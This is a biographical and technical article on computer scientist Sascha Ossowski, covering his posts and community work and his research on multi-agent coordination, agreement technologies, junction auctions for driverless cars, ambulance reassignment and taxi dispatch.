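# Sascha Ossowski: career and work on multi-agent systems

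## Training, posts and role in the European research community

Sascha Ossowski is a computer scientist and full professor at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos (URJC), a public university in Madrid. He works on multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence, and above all on how programs with separate goals can coordinate and reach agreements. He began with coordination in the 1990s, moved on to applications in traffic and emergency services, and has recently turned to programs that represent human values. He also helped found the association that runs two regular European meetings in the field. Most of his publications have several authors, and the same small group of Madrid colleagues often appears among his co-authors.

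A software agent is a program that pursues goals and chooses its own actions, often on behalf of a person or organisation. When several agents interact, they form a multi-agent system. Suppose that two driverless cars approach a junction without traffic lights, on roads that cross, and that each is steered by an agent whose goal is to get its passenger to work quickly. If both cars go, they collide, and if both wait, they lose time needlessly. One car should go first, but each passenger would prefer it to be theirs. Neither agent can solve this just by planning its own trip better, because the best action for each depends on what the other does.

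Coordination means managing the ways in which one agent's actions help or hinder another's. Cars at the junction get in each other's way, but they can also help each other. When one car crosses, it holds up the side road, and an oncoming car can use the same gap. Engineers can manage these effects in several ways. A traffic light imposes an order from outside, but it also stops cars when nobody is coming. A priority rule, such as giving way to the right, lets the agents work out the order themselves, but the order doesn't depend on who is in a hurry. The agents could also bargain, so that a late passenger pays the other to wait, though this favours passengers who have money.

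A multi-agent system is open when agents built by different parties can join and leave, as on public roads, where cars come from many manufacturers. Whoever sets the rules cannot control how each manufacturer writes its agent, or assume that an agent will report honestly how urgent its trip is. Much of this difficulty would go away if one company made every car, because its engineers could write all the agents to minimise total delay. In an open system, the rule-maker can only shape the setting in which the agents meet, through rules, penalties and records of who kept a promise. *Agreement Computing*, by Sierra, Botti and Ossowski, starts from the observation that computers and networks mediate most business and leisure transactions, and gives the concept of agreement a central role in open software systems.

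### From Oldenburg to Madrid

Ossowski received a master's degree in informatics from the University of Oldenburg, Germany, in 1993, according to his University Rey Juan Carlos CV. He then held a research fellowship in the artificial intelligence department of the Technical University of Madrid (UPM). The European Union funded the fellowship through its Human Capital and Mobility programme and that programme's successor, Training and Mobility of Researchers, which paid for scientists to work in other European countries. UPM awarded him a doctorate in artificial intelligence in 1997 for research on coordination among agents.

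He stayed in Madrid and moved to URJC, but the CV does not say when. The *Resolución de 16 de septiembre de 2009* (2009), published in Spain's official gazette, the *Boletín Oficial del Estado* (BOE), records his promotion there to *catedrático*, the Spanish rank of full professor. The rector, Pedro González-Trevijano, appointed him under his full name, Dirk Sascha Ossowski, after a competition that the university had opened that July. The chair belongs to the official field of "computer science and artificial intelligence", in which his three closest colleagues at URJC now also hold posts.

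The CV credits him with more than 200 research papers and more than 20 edited books, proceedings and special issues of journals, and describes him as principal investigator on numerous regional, national and European grants. The CV has no date, but these totals are probably from about 2013, because the page that carries it announces a book from that year, *Agreement Technologies*, as new. He has continued to publish since then, and his record on the research portal of Consorcio Madroño, a consortium of university libraries in the Madrid region, includes journal articles and conference papers from 2026.

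The same record lists eight doctoral theses that he directed or co-directed between 2004 and 2016, on subjects close to his own interests. Juan Manuel Serrano Hidalgo (2004) analysed and designed the artificial languages in which software agents communicate. Matteo Vasirani (2009) used market mechanisms to manage urban road traffic, and Ramón Hermoso (2011) treated trust as a means of coordination. Moser Silva Fagundes (2012) studied how an agent should plan a series of decisions where norms apply. Norms are rules that state what agents must, may or must not do, and an agent may be able to break them at a cost. Radu-Casian Mihailescu (2014) worked on electricity networks. Ossowski had a lesser role in a ninth thesis, which Jeremias Dötterl completed in 2021, on tasks that mobile workers can pass to one another. Jürgen Dunkel and Ralf Bruns co-directed it.

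Some of these ties have lasted. Mihailescu and Bruns are both on the team of a project on human values in AI that started at URJC in September 2025, more than ten years after Mihailescu finished his doctorate.

### CETINIA

The CV also names Ossowski as director of the Centre for Intelligent Information Technologies (CETINIA), without saying when he took the post. He was therefore director in about 2013, but it is less certain that he held the post in later years. In 2024, he and his colleague Holger Billhardt were joint principal investigators of a one-year URJC grant for a "high-performance" research group in artificial intelligence.

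The artificial intelligence group at University Rey Juan Carlos does its research within CETINIA. The group studies both the foundations and the applications of AI. The university says the group's main objective is explainable and trustworthy AI, especially for large open distributed systems, where computing happens in many places at once with no single machine in charge.

According to news that CETINIA published between 2016 and 2020, its members coordinated a research programme on ambient intelligence in large facilities, with funding from the regional government of Madrid. The programme used social modelling to study ambient intelligence, which means sensors and computers that are part of a building and respond to the people in it. Members also helped to run the workshop on Agents in Traffic and Transportation in New York in 2016 and in Stockholm in 2018, a workshop on smart cities in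 Toledo, and two conference tracks in Porto. In October 2020 they gave the opening lecture at a conference on practical applications of agents, which the pandemic had moved online from L'Aquila in Italy.

### A European association for the field

Ossowski's most lasting contribution to organising the field is probably the European Association for Multi-Agent Systems (EURAMAS), a non-profit that promotes European science and technology in the area. EURAMAS gives 2009 as its founding year. According to his CV, Ossowski co-founded the association and was the first chair of its board of directors.

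Before EURAMAS gave them a permanent organisation, European agent researchers had already been meeting for some years at the European Workshop on Multi-Agent Systems (EUMAS). The workshop was first held in Oxford in 2003 and moved to a different city every year. The entry *3. EUMAS 2005* in the dblp bibliography lists Ossowski as one of the six editors of the proceedings of the 2005 workshop in Brussels.

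A timetable from May 2009 illustrates how closely the various bodies overlapped. IFAAMAS, the international foundation for research on agents, scheduled a meeting on the EURAMAS bylaws for the early evening of 13 May, directly between a meeting of the EUMAS board and one of its own board. The bylaws meeting was open to anyone, but the board meetings were for members only. The management committee of the European research network on agreement technologies, which Ossowski chaired, was due to meet two days later.

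EURAMAS's *objectives and activities* lists broad purposes, which include being a representative forum for European experts, working with other scientific bodies, companies and governments, and granting scholarships and awards. The association's most practical task is to look after a set of "designated events". Organisers of these events must keep fees as low as possible while budgeting for a small profit, and they must send their budget to the treasurer at least a month ahead. They pass 30% of any profit to EURAMAS, which covers up to 30% of any loss. The board approved these guidelines in October 2022, long after Ossowski's time as first chair, so they may not reflect the arrangements he set up.

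Members elect the board by electronic vote. It has twelve directors with four-year terms, and six seats come up for election every two years, according to the Technical University of Crete in 2020. Georgios Chalkiadakis, a professor at the university, had been deputy chair since March 2018 and became chair on 1 October 2020. Viviana Mascardi of the University of Genoa succeeded him in April 2022.

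The two main designated events are EUMAS and the European Agent Systems Summer School (EASSS). EUMAS has grown from a workshop into a conference with formal proceedings, and has met almost every year since 2003, once in Hammamet, Tunisia. At the summer school, experienced researchers teach beginners and colleagues from neighbouring subjects. Both events remain small. In September 2025 they met back to back in Bucharest, where EUMAS drew about 50 delegates and the school had 34 registered students. The students had two days of tutorials and then joined the conference for a day. EURAMAS scheduled the 2026 editions together again, in Malmö, Sweden.

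At this size, EUMAS lets people get to know one another's work, and doctoral students can show a poster to most of the researchers present. The topics have changed as the field has developed. The invited speakers in Bucharest included Andrei Rusu of the automation company UiPath, who spoke on making "agentic" workflows reliable, and Amit Chopra, who spoke on the foundations of agentic AI. "Agentic" is the current word for AI systems that act with some independence, which researchers on software agents were studying well before EURAMAS existed.

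Ossowski has also held positions beyond Europe. His CV lists him as a board member of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), which sponsors AAMAS, the field's annual international conference. According to IFAAMAS, the conference began in 2002 as a merger of three older meetings. The foundation's board has 27 directors, who serve six-year terms. Ossowski's term has almost certainly ended, since the foundation's 2025 and 2026 board pages include his name only in a long alphabetical list after the serving directors, apparently a list of former ones.

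Ossowski's CV also lists him on the steering committee of the Symposium on Applied Computing. This annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society of computer scientists, covers much more than agents. Like the CV's other undated entries, this one is best taken as describing his position in about 2013.

### The main collaborators

Three colleagues at URJC appear again and again beside Ossowski, and it helps to know them before coming to the research itself.

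Holger Billhardt became a full professor at URJC in December 2018 (BOE, 2018). His early work with Ossowski was on trust, which matters in open systems because an agent has to decide whether to rely on a partner that somebody else built. Hermoso, Billhardt and Ossowski published *Integrating Trust in Virtual Organisations* in 2007, and that year they and Roberto Centeno also presented a testbed for comparing models of trust. According to Billhardt's record at Consorcio Madroño, he and Ossowski later worked on taxi fleets and bicycle hire, and then on human values. Billhardt and Joaquín Arias now lead the values project that began in 2025, and Ossowski is on the team.

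Alberto Fernández Gil, who usually signs as Alberto Fernández, rose to the same rank under BOE's *Resolución de 24 de octubre de 2022* (2022). He and Ossowski worked together in the 2000s on services in the semantic web, a project to describe online information precisely enough for programs, as well as people, to use. An agent could then find an unfamiliar service, judge whether it fitted the task, and combine it with others. Fernández, Ossowski and Vasirani wrote the chapter on general architecture for a 2008 book on the subject, which also had a chapter on healthcare. Fernández later took part in much of the work on transport and on values. In 2015 he, Billhardt and Ossowski published a Spanish textbook of solved exercises in artificial intelligence.

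Marin Lujak is the most recent of the three to gain a senior post at URJC. The university made him *profesor titular*, a tenured associate professor, under BOE's *Resolución de 5 de marzo de 2025* (2025). He was already working with the group by 2013, when he and Billhardt contributed a chapter on coordinating emergency medical assistance to the book that Ossowski edited. Lujak specialises in allocating tasks and routes among many vehicles or robots, and in 2024 he was first author of a paper with Ossowski, Fernández, Billhardt and others on sharing out tasks in line with human values. He was also a member of the EURAMAS board from 2020 to 2024 and its treasurer for the last two of those years.

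Lujak and Fernández are joint principal investigators of a project on intelligent support for disaster response that runs through 2026. Ossowski takes part as a researcher, as he does in the values project. The leaders of both of his current projects are colleagues he has worked with for a decade or more.

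## From coordination to agreement technologies, 1995–2013

In his early research, Ossowski asked how agents that pursue their own goals can solve a shared problem without a central controller. He and Ana García-Serrano, his supervisor at UPM, published a model of coordination in 1995. *Co-ordination in Artificial Agent Societies* (1999) brings together four years of his work, including his doctoral research, and traces one mechanism from its roots in sociology to a program for managing traffic.

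At the time, most systems for shared problem solving had a central coordinator that directed the agents, or gave every agent a copy of the same central procedure. One team usually wrote all the agents, so it could also make them benevolent, meaning that each would help the others whenever it could. Ossowski kept the single design team but made the agents self-interested. Each agent mainly pursues its own local goals, and the designer uses norms to direct that effort towards the shared goal. Self-interest was a design choice in this work, but in the open systems he turned to later, designers have to expect it from agents they did not write.

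### Structural co-operation

Ossowski called his mechanism structural co-operation. The book's chapter on it, *Emergent Co-ordination by Structural Co-operation* (1999), starts from social science theories that explain social behaviour by the purpose it serves, then applies the idea of social structure to software.

Each agent first uses its knowledge of its surroundings to detect a problem and find plans that would solve it. It then uses social knowledge to work out how its plans and other agents' plans affect one another, since one agent's plan may block another's or make it possible. These dependences determine each agent's bargaining power. An agent that can reach its goals alone has little reason to compromise, but one whose plans others can spoil must make concessions. Norms then change what agents may do, and therefore who depends on whom.

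To work out which compromise the agents will reach, Ossowski used bargaining theory, the part of game theory about parties who would all gain from a deal but prefer different deals. The model draws on work that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. For two agents, let u₁ and u₂ be how well each one reaches its goals under a joint plan, and let d₁ and d₂ be how well each would do with no deal. Among the plans that leave neither agent worse off than no deal, Nash's solution is the one with the largest product:

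(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Suppose two agents manage neighbouring stretches of motorway, north and south, and there is a jam in the north. They can agree on a full diversion through the south, worth 8 to north and 4 to south, or a partial diversion, worth 5 to north and 8 to south. If they reach no deal, north diverts its traffic anyway, which leaves north with 4 and south with 2. The product of the agents' gains over no deal is 4 × 2 = 8 for the full diversion and 1 × 6 = 6 for the partial one, so they choose the full diversion.

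The designer then adds a norm that north may not divert traffic without south's consent. Without a deal, north now gets only 1 and south gets 3. The product falls to 7 × 1 = 7 for the full diversion and rises to 4 × 5 = 20 for the partial one, so the agents switch to the partial diversion. This plan also has the higher total, 13 against 12, although neither agent is trying to maximize it. The designer has improved the shared result just by changing what happens when the agents fail to agree.

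The method depends on accurate numerical scores. Ossowski and Omicini noted in *Coordination knowledge engineering* (2002) that such scores are only approximations in many real settings, so the plan with the best score may not be the best in practice. Models that represent the reasons for a conflict directly, such as "this plan blocks that one", suffer less from this problem, but the social theories behind them offer no sound formal method for choosing a plan. Structural co-operation combines the two approaches, using social theory to model the dependences and bargaining theory to choose a plan.

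### Traffic control around Barcelona

Ossowski tested the mechanism on the urban motorways around Barcelona, where his colleagues at UPM had already applied a system called TRYS. Cuena, Hernandez and Molina presented TRYS in *An Intelligent Model for Road Traffic Management in the Motorway Network* (1996) as an environment for building programs that manage traffic in real time. The new version, TRYSA2, was an experimental decision support system that advised traffic managers.

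In *A Case of Multiagent Decision Support* (1998), Ossowski, Cuena and García-Serrano explained that the problem suited autonomous agents because traffic decisions were already made at different places in the network. It was therefore natural to give each place an agent that could reason about its local problems. Because coordinating these agents was complicated, the team let the overall advice emerge from the agents' self-interested interactions.

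*Multiagent architectures for intelligent traffic management systems* (2002), by Hernández, Ossowski and García-Serrano, compares the system with a centralised version of TRYS. The agents in both systems used similar reasoning for local traffic problems, but the centralised version combined their proposals through a central mechanism, while the agents in the other system dealt directly with one another. Any difference in the results should therefore come mostly from the coordination.

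José Cuena, who headed the research group and helped develop the original TRYS, wrote the foreword to Ossowski's book. He concluded that the work proved it was feasible to build applications as societies of agents, though he noted that it dealt with a particular class of problems. This modest claim is probably appropriate for a prototype, since a system can coordinate well enough to give useful advice without making traffic flow better than a centralised system would.

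### Rules in the environment and reasoning in the agent

Structural co-operation suits a closed system, where one team controls every agent. Ossowski and Omicini used the Contract Net protocol of 1980 to illustrate the difficulty of opening such a system. In this protocol, an agent announces a task and others volunteer to do it. The protocol relies on the volunteers being benevolent, which a designer can guarantee only in a closed system. Fully decentralised coordination has a similar weakness, because each agent's success depends on assumptions about how the others will behave.

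The two researchers therefore adopted a distinction that Michael Schumacher had introduced in 2001. In subjective coordination, an agent monitors the interactions relevant to it and chooses actions that bring it closer to its goals. In objective coordination, an engineer shapes the interactions from outside so that the system as a whole behaves as intended. For example, a driverless car's agent coordinates subjectively when it slows the car because it predicts that another car will cross, while a traffic light at the same junction is a form of objective coordination.

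Objective coordination need not take away an agent's independence. For example, an online auction might run on a communication channel that blocks any bid above a bidder's deposit. An agent is free to join or stay away, and it can reason about its bids however it likes, but it cannot bypass the limit. The engineer controls the effects of the agent's actions without needing to see or change its program.

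Ossowski and Omicini argued that designers need both kinds of coordination, and developed the argument further in 2003. An agent has no power to make others keep their word, whereas rules in the environment can hold even for agents that nobody has inspected. Because those rules cannot settle every case in advance, agents are still needed to respond to cases as they arise.

### The origin of agreement technologies

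The next step was to make agreements the basis of interaction in open systems. In 2008, Ossowski published a paper on coordination with the subtitle "towards a technology of agreement", but the term "agreement technologies" was already in use. In the preface to *Agreement Technologies* (2013), which he edited, Ossowski credits the term to the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who used it in conversations at the AAMAS conference in 2004. Nicholas Jennings, another leading agent researcher, used it as the title of a keynote talk in 2005 and of a three-page conference paper in 2007.

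Carles Sierra, of the Spanish research council's artificial intelligence institute, was among the first to define the field of agreement technologies. He set out five key areas as its building blocks in 2007, within a Spanish research project on the subject under the national Consolider programme.

Agreement technologies are methods that let software agents reach, carry out and monitor agreements acceptable to the people they act for. In the opening chapter of *Agreement Technologies*, Ossowski, Sierra and Botti build the approach from two parts. A set of norms defines which agreements are possible, and an interaction mechanism lets agents make agreements and then carry them out. These roughly match objective and subjective coordination, since the norms come from outside the agents and the bargaining depends on their own reasoning.

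### The five layers

Ossowski and colleagues arrange Sierra's five areas as a tower in which each layer supports the ones above it. To see how the layers work together, suppose a pharmacy needs a courier to take chilled medicine to a patient by six o'clock. It leaves the arrangements to a software agent, which has to deal with the agents of several unfamiliar delivery firms.

Semantics is at the bottom, because the agents must understand each other's terms before they can agree on anything. One firm may count a parcel as delivered when the driver leaves it at the door, while the pharmacy may count it as delivered only when the patient has it. If each agent has its own ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, the agents have to work out which of their terms correspond.

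Norms come next, and they limit which agreements are valid. The marketplace may require couriers to be licensed to carry medicine and to refund late deliveries. The licence requirement rules out a cheap offer from an unlicensed driver, even if the pharmacy would like to accept it. A firm can still refuse to pay a refund it owes, but the marketplace may then exclude the firm.

Organisations narrow the choice further by giving agents roles, each with its own goals and powers. The pharmacy's agent may be allowed to spend up to €20, and a firm's dispatcher may be able to commit the firm's own drivers but not a partner firm's. If one firm has a chilled box and another has a free driver, the two can form a team, but they have to agree on who does what.

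In the fourth layer, argumentation and negotiation, the agents choose one agreement from those that remain. One firm asks for €18, and the pharmacy's agent offers €12. They might not reach an agreement if they exchanged only prices, but argumentation lets them give reasons. The firm's agent explains that a closed road makes delivery by six expensive. The pharmacy's agent finds out that the patient can wait until seven, and they settle on €13 for delivery by half past six.

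Trust is at the top of the tower. The pharmacy's agent records whether the medicine arrived cold and on time, and consults the record when it next needs a courier. If it has never used a firm, it can ask other agents about the firm's reputation. Information can also travel back down. For example, if many couriers turn out to be unreliable, the marketplace could add a norm requiring couriers to pay a deposit.

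Norms and trust can partly replace each other. If a marketplace enforces its rules strictly, customers need to know less about a courier's history, but enforcement costs money. If enforcement is weak, past behaviour matters more, and a new firm with no record will find it harder to get work.

### The European network

Ossowski chaired COST Action IC0801, the European network on agreement technologies. COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) pays for researchers to meet and visit one another, but not for the research itself. According to the University of Zagreb's project record, *Agreement Technologies*, the Action ran from 17 October 2008 to 16 October 2012.

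Ossowski's 2013 slides, *Agreement Technologies*, list a total budget of €433,281 for the Action. Half went on meetings, 28% on short research visits, 7% on training and most of the rest on administration. The Action had 193 members in five working groups, one for each layer, and included 25 COST countries and eight institutions elsewhere. Its budget was about €2,200 per member over four years, which would cover a few trips but not a researcher's salary.

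The network was most successful at getting people to work together. The Action originally planned 15 research visits but supported 94, which lasted 30 days on average. Early-career researchers made 84% of them. More than 400 students attended training schools that included sessions on agreement technologies. The first international conference on the subject, in Dubrovnik, had about 80 participants and ended on the last day of the Action.

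Ossowski also lists 190 joint publications among the Action's results. The meetings and visits probably helped bring some of the co-authors together, but the findings came from the research projects behind the papers, and it is hard to know how many of the papers would have appeared without the Action. The Spanish Consolider project, by contrast, funded research, including part of the work by Ossowski, Sierra and Botti. Its researchers also held three industry days, where they showed their work to companies and proposed solutions to the companies' problems.

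The Action's main publication was the book *Agreement Technologies*, released in January 2013. More than 90 members contributed to its 37 chapters, and Ossowski edited it with 15 co-editors. Most of the book surveys existing research, including work from before the Action. The last part describes applications, such as an electronic market for water rights and a call centre where programs use arguments to support customers.

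### What the idea of agreement adds

Researchers had studied negotiation and norms for many years before the term "agreement technologies" appeared, and its five layers are largely existing fields. A sceptic could say that the term only grouped them under one heading. Sierra and colleagues made a more specific proposal in *Agreement Computing* (2011), that programs should create explicit agreements while they run and check their interactions against those agreements.

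The idea comes from ordinary programming. When a team writes a large program, its members agree in advance on what each part will do and what information the parts will exchange. In an open system, a program may have to work with another that its programmer never knew about, so the two programs have to reach this agreement themselves. The agreement would cover the meaning of the data, the order of messages and any limits on the work.

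The three researchers compare the check to type-checking, in which a computer tests whether code has received the right kind of data, such as a number rather than a word. An agreement check would test whether each step of an interaction fits the deal. For example, the check would fail if the courier's agent tried to charge €15 after agreeing on €13.

Negotiation can produce a price and norms can set limits on it, but an explicit agreement adds a record of both that the two agents can use later. Trust can then be measured by whether an agent did what it had agreed to do. In 2011, however, this was a research agenda with no experiment to support it. It also left open what makes an agreement acceptable beyond the parties' preferences, and Ossowski and his colleagues turned to human values only later.

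Other researchers modified the tower. In *Reasoning for Agreement Technologies*, Boella and van der Torre replaced the layers with interacting reasoning processes and included reasoning about dependence, which had been central to Ossowski's early work. Argente and colleagues (2013) studied how the five areas relate to the environment in which agents act, which can help or restrict them. Both changes suggest that the tower is more useful for describing the field than for designing software.

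Sierra and colleagues described several unsolved problems. They knew of no large-scale method for matching ontologies, and the web had too many ontologies to match by hand. Agents would have to adapt to new norms while running, but most methods for checking code assumed that nothing would change. Nobody had worked out how agents could create a suitable organisation on the spot. In negotiation, agents would have to deal with others whose programs they could not inspect, under rules that might change. Much of game theory assumes a static world, as did the bargaining model Ossowski had used in the 1990s.

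Trust raised a different problem, because an agent may break an agreement when it gains by doing so. Cryptography can largely establish who an agent is, but it cannot guarantee what the agent will do. A program whose code is open to inspection can carry a mathematical proof that it will behave in a certain way. This doesn't work for a service that runs on somebody else's computer, and the three researchers knew of no definitive solution for such services.

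## Traffic, ambulances and taxis, 2008–2022

Ossowski and his colleagues tested their ideas mainly on vehicles, because one vehicle's route or job affects what the others can do. In simulations, they auctioned crossing times at road junctions, matched ambulances with patients, and paid taxi drivers to swap customers. The ambulance study replayed real emergency calls, but none of the papers reports everyday use of these systems by a city, ambulance service or taxi company.

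### Booking a way through a junction

In 2008, the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed that driverless cars could cross junctions without traffic lights by booking space in advance. A software agent drives each car, and an agent called the intersection manager runs the junction. As a car approaches, its agent sends the manager its arrival time, speed, lane and intended turn. The manager simulates the car's path and confirms the booking if no other car has booked the same space at the same moment. Otherwise, the car slows down and its agent sends another request. In simulations with balanced traffic, cars lost far less time than at traffic lights.

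Dresner and Stone's intersection manager handles requests in the order they arrive, however urgent the trip. Ossowski worked on an auction to replace that rule with Matteo Vasirani, whose doctoral thesis he supervised. In *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, Vasirani and Ossowski (2012) divide the junction into a grid of small squares and time into short steps. To cross, a car needs a particular set of squares at particular moments, and only part of that set would be useless to it. The manager therefore runs a combinatorial auction, in which buyers bid for whole bundles of items.

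Each car includes a bid in its booking request. The manager collects bids for one second, then spends another second looking for the set of compatible bids with the highest total. Winning cars pay what they bid, and the others slow down and try again.

Suppose three cars reach a junction together. The eastbound car's path crosses those of a northbound and a southbound car, whose own paths don't cross. The eastbound car bids 150 cents, and the other two bid 90 and 80. Together they bid 170 cents, which is more than 150, so the manager lets them through and the eastbound car waits. If the eastbound car had bid 200 cents, it would have crossed alone, and the accepted bids would have been worth more, but only one car would have crossed instead of two.

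The auction has to work fast, and an exact search for the best set of bids could take too long. The manager therefore uses a partly random search that keeps the best answer found so far. In at least 96% of tests, the value found after one second was within 5% of the value found after 100 seconds.

Winners pay their own bids, so a driver can gain by bidding less than the crossing is worth to them. Another auction payment rule removes this incentive, but Vasirani and Ossowski also considered it too slow to compute for bundles. They argued that low bids would only reduce the manager's income. This is probably too optimistic, because if some drivers lower their bids more than others, the crossing may go to someone who values it less.

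### Who gained, and what it cost

Vasirani and Ossowski first simulated half an hour of traffic at a single junction, with between 29 and 832 cars. Most bids were close to 100 cents. High bidders lost about 30% less time than low bidders, but bidding more than 1,000 cents brought little further benefit, because even the highest bidder can get stuck behind a slower car.

In light traffic, the average delay was about the same as under first come, first served. In heavy traffic it was noticeably higher, and the manager rejected up to four times as many requests. This is because one large bid can hold up several cars whose smaller bids add up to less, as in the example of the eastbound car.

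The second part of the design tries to reduce this cost by keeping too many cars from reaching the same junction. Each manager sets a minimum price for cars arriving from each road, and adjusts it as demand changes:

new price = old price + old price × (demand − supply) / supply

Demand is the number of cars that want to cross from that road, and supply is the number the manager is willing to serve. With a price of 40 cents, a supply of 20 cars and a demand of 30, the new price is 40 + 40 × 10/20 = 60 cents. If demand then falls to 10 cars, the price halves to 30 cents. Supply is set at half the density at which traffic flows best, so the price starts to rise well before a jam forms. The paper allows prices to fall to zero, but under this formula a price of zero could never rise again, so a working system would need a small positive minimum.

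Managers don't negotiate with one another. Drivers' agents see the prices and choose the shortest route on which they can afford every junction, so high prices push traffic towards quieter roads. In the terms Ossowski had used ten years earlier, this is objective coordination, because the prices influence the agents but each agent still chooses its own route.

The researchers tested the combined system on a simplified map of Madrid's main roads, with more than 11,000 cars setting off within 50 minutes. Average travel times were shorter than under first come, first served on 30 of the 42 routes between the seven entry and exit points. On one route, the average trip fell from 56 minutes to 22. On another, where the prices didn't deter enough drivers, it rose from just under 10 minutes to 12.5. Drivers who bid between 150 and 200 cents had about half the delay of those who bid less than 50.

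Adding the auction to minimum prices slightly increased average travel times. Drivers in the first come, first served simulation always took the route that would be shortest on empty roads, even when it was jammed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling drivers where the congestion is, which a navigation app could do without charging anyone.

The system also needs every car to be driverless and able to communicate with the junction. When Vasirani and Ossowski were writing, several carmakers expected self-driving technology to become affordable in about a decade.

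### Is it fair to sell priority on a public road?

The auction uses bids to measure how highly drivers value their time, but a driver may bid high only because they have more money. A cleaner who will lose a day's pay by arriving late may bid 50 cents, while a wealthy person on a shopping trip bids 200 cents without much thought. The shopper would go first, even though the delay matters more to the cleaner.

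Vasirani and Ossowski raised this objection in a footnote, and replied that richer drivers would contribute more towards maintaining and extending the roads. That reply depends on the money being spent on roads, and future improvements don't help a poorer driver get to work today. They also said that no driver could be turned away forever, because once the manager has rejected a car waiting at the line, it ignores requests from cars behind it. But this rule applies to each lane separately, so it isn't clear what would stop richer drivers on the crossing road from repeatedly outbidding the car at the front.

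Three members of URJC's law faculty later examined the design with Fernández, Billhardt and Ossowski. In *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández et al., 2020), they described the system in eight plain statements that a lawyer could check without understanding the algorithm. They compared each statement with Spanish and European law, then asked whether to change the law or the system.

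Three of the eight statements complied with existing law, including the use of a sealed-bid auction and the option of running a junction for profit under a public concession. Two needed new traffic law, because Spanish rules did not provide for driverless cars or intersection managers. The other three concerned prices, and for these the team recommended changing the system.

Spanish law treats roads as public property that everyone may use on equal terms. Santos and colleagues concluded that the original auction would violate freedom of movement, because a driver who couldn't pay had no guaranteed way across. They proposed free passage for any driver who had waited a certain time, and a maximum price set by the authorities. A junction that reached that price could temporarily close to new bookings.

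They did not think charging for roads, or charging some drivers more than others, was unlawful in itself. Spain's Supreme Court had accepted different tolls for different users, and European law lets each country decide whether taxpayers or drivers pay for roads. The team therefore proposed that ambulances and other emergency vehicles should cross first and for free, and that low-emission cars, full cars and disabled drivers could get discounts. Managers would keep records of bids and bookings, usually for five years, so auditors could check for discrimination.

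These changes address part of the fairness objection. They guarantee that a poor driver can cross, but not that the driver will cross as soon as a richer one with a less urgent trip. Santos and colleagues considered the algorithm neutral because it doesn't build profiles of users, but a rule can sort people by income without using any information about them. They mentioned possible income-based discounts but didn't work out how these would affect the bidding.

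The team also left open how long the wait for free passage should be. With a short wait, many drivers may stop bidding and the prices will no longer spread out the traffic, while a long wait makes free passage useless to someone who is late for work. A price cap has a similar drawback, since it limits the price just when congestion is worst. The team left building these changes into the auction and measuring their effect for future work. They also called for reform of contract law, whose rules on consent don't fit a deal between two software agents.

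### Changing an ambulance's destination

Ambulances pose a simpler problem in one respect, because one service directs them all and nobody has to bid with their own money. *Dynamic Coordination of Ambulances for Emergency Medical Assistance Services* (Billhardt, Lujak and colleagues, 2014) studied SUMMA112, the emergency medical service for the Madrid region. Fernández and Ossowski were co-authors, as was Vicente Sánchez-Brunete of SUMMA112.

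For the most serious cases, SUMMA112 sent the nearest free ambulance with advanced life support to whoever had called first, and normally kept to that decision. Suppose ambulance A is eight minutes from a patient and ambulance B is nine, so A sets off. A second patient then calls, three minutes from A but 14 from B. If A keeps going, the two journeys total about 22 minutes (8 + 14). If the ambulances swap patients, the journeys total about 12 minutes (9 + 3). The first patient waits a minute longer, and the second waits 11 minutes less.

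The researchers' system checks for such swaps whenever a new patient calls or an ambulance becomes free. It calculates the assignment with the lowest total travel time by simulating an auction in which patients bid for ambulances. The bids involve no real money and don't depend on a patient's wealth.

A second method moves idle ambulances to where the next patients are likely to be. The program assigns each place in the region to its nearest idle ambulance, then moves each ambulance towards the centre of expected demand in its area. These moves change the areas, so the program repeats the process, 50 times in the experiments. It estimates demand from past calls for each hour and day of the week.

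To test both methods, Billhardt and colleagues replayed the calls of 1,609 severely ill patients from ten days in 2009, with 29 ambulances and 29 hospitals. They simulated the ambulances' journeys using a route-planning service that ignored traffic. Average arrival time fell from 11 minutes 45 seconds under SUMMA112's usual method to 9 minutes 54 seconds with both new methods. The share of patients reached within 14 minutes rose from 72% to 84%.

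Most of the gain came from moving idle ambulances, which alone reduced the average wait to 10 minutes 4 seconds. Reassignment alone affected only 168 of the 1,609 patients. They waited 1 minute 16 seconds less on average, which is about eight seconds per patient across all 1,609. Reassignment matters more on very busy days. When the researchers combined four days' calls into one, it affected 562 of the 703 patients, and their average wait fell from almost 21 minutes to under 14.

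Reassignment alone added no driving, but using both methods together increased each ambulance's daily distance from 96 to about 300 kilometres. Billhardt and colleagues left it to politicians to decide whether faster arrivals justified the expense, and pointed out that the usual alternative is to buy more ambulances.

Reassignment can also go wrong, because the program finds the best assignment only for patients who have already called. In one case, it sent an ambulance away from an area shortly before someone there fell ill, and that patient waited 33 minutes instead of 14.

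The demand estimates used data from all of 2009, including the ten test days, which gave them an unfair advantage. The advantage was probably small, because each test day was only one of about 52 days used for any estimate.

### Paying taxi drivers to swap customers

An ambulance crew is paid whichever patient it collects, but a self-employed taxi driver may lose money by giving up a nearby customer for a distant one. In *Taxi Dispatching Strategies with Compensations* (2019), Billhardt, Fernández, Ossowski and colleagues adapted the ambulance method to give drivers a reason to accept such a switch.

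In their example, taxi 1 is one kilometre from its customer when a second customer appears three kilometres from taxi 2, so the two taxis would drive four kilometres in total. If taxi 1 takes the second customer instead, it drives 1.5 kilometres and taxi 2 drives two to reach the first, for a total of 3.5. The swap saves half a kilometre overall, but taxi 1 drives half a kilometre further.

A dispatch service therefore makes up the difference. The driver with the longer journey gets the same net income as before, plus the normal profit for the extra distance. The driver with the shorter journey earns the same as before in less time and pays the saved running costs to the service. The service goes ahead only if its running total of payments stays at or above zero.

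The study used a fare of €1.05 and running costs of €0.20 per kilometre. If both customers' trips are equally long, taxi 1 should receive 0.5 × €1.05, or about €0.53, while taxi 2 pays 1 × €0.20. The service loses about €0.33, so it can make this swap only if earlier swaps have left it enough money. For a swap like this to pay for itself, one driver must save more than five times the distance the other adds, which rules out many swaps that would shorten the total distance.

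Billhardt and colleagues simulated 1,000 taxis serving random customers for five hours in an area about the size of central Madrid. They compared their method with one that never changes an assignment but sends taxis to the nearest customers when taxis are scarce. The best results came from choosing swaps based on both the distance they saved and the money they brought in.

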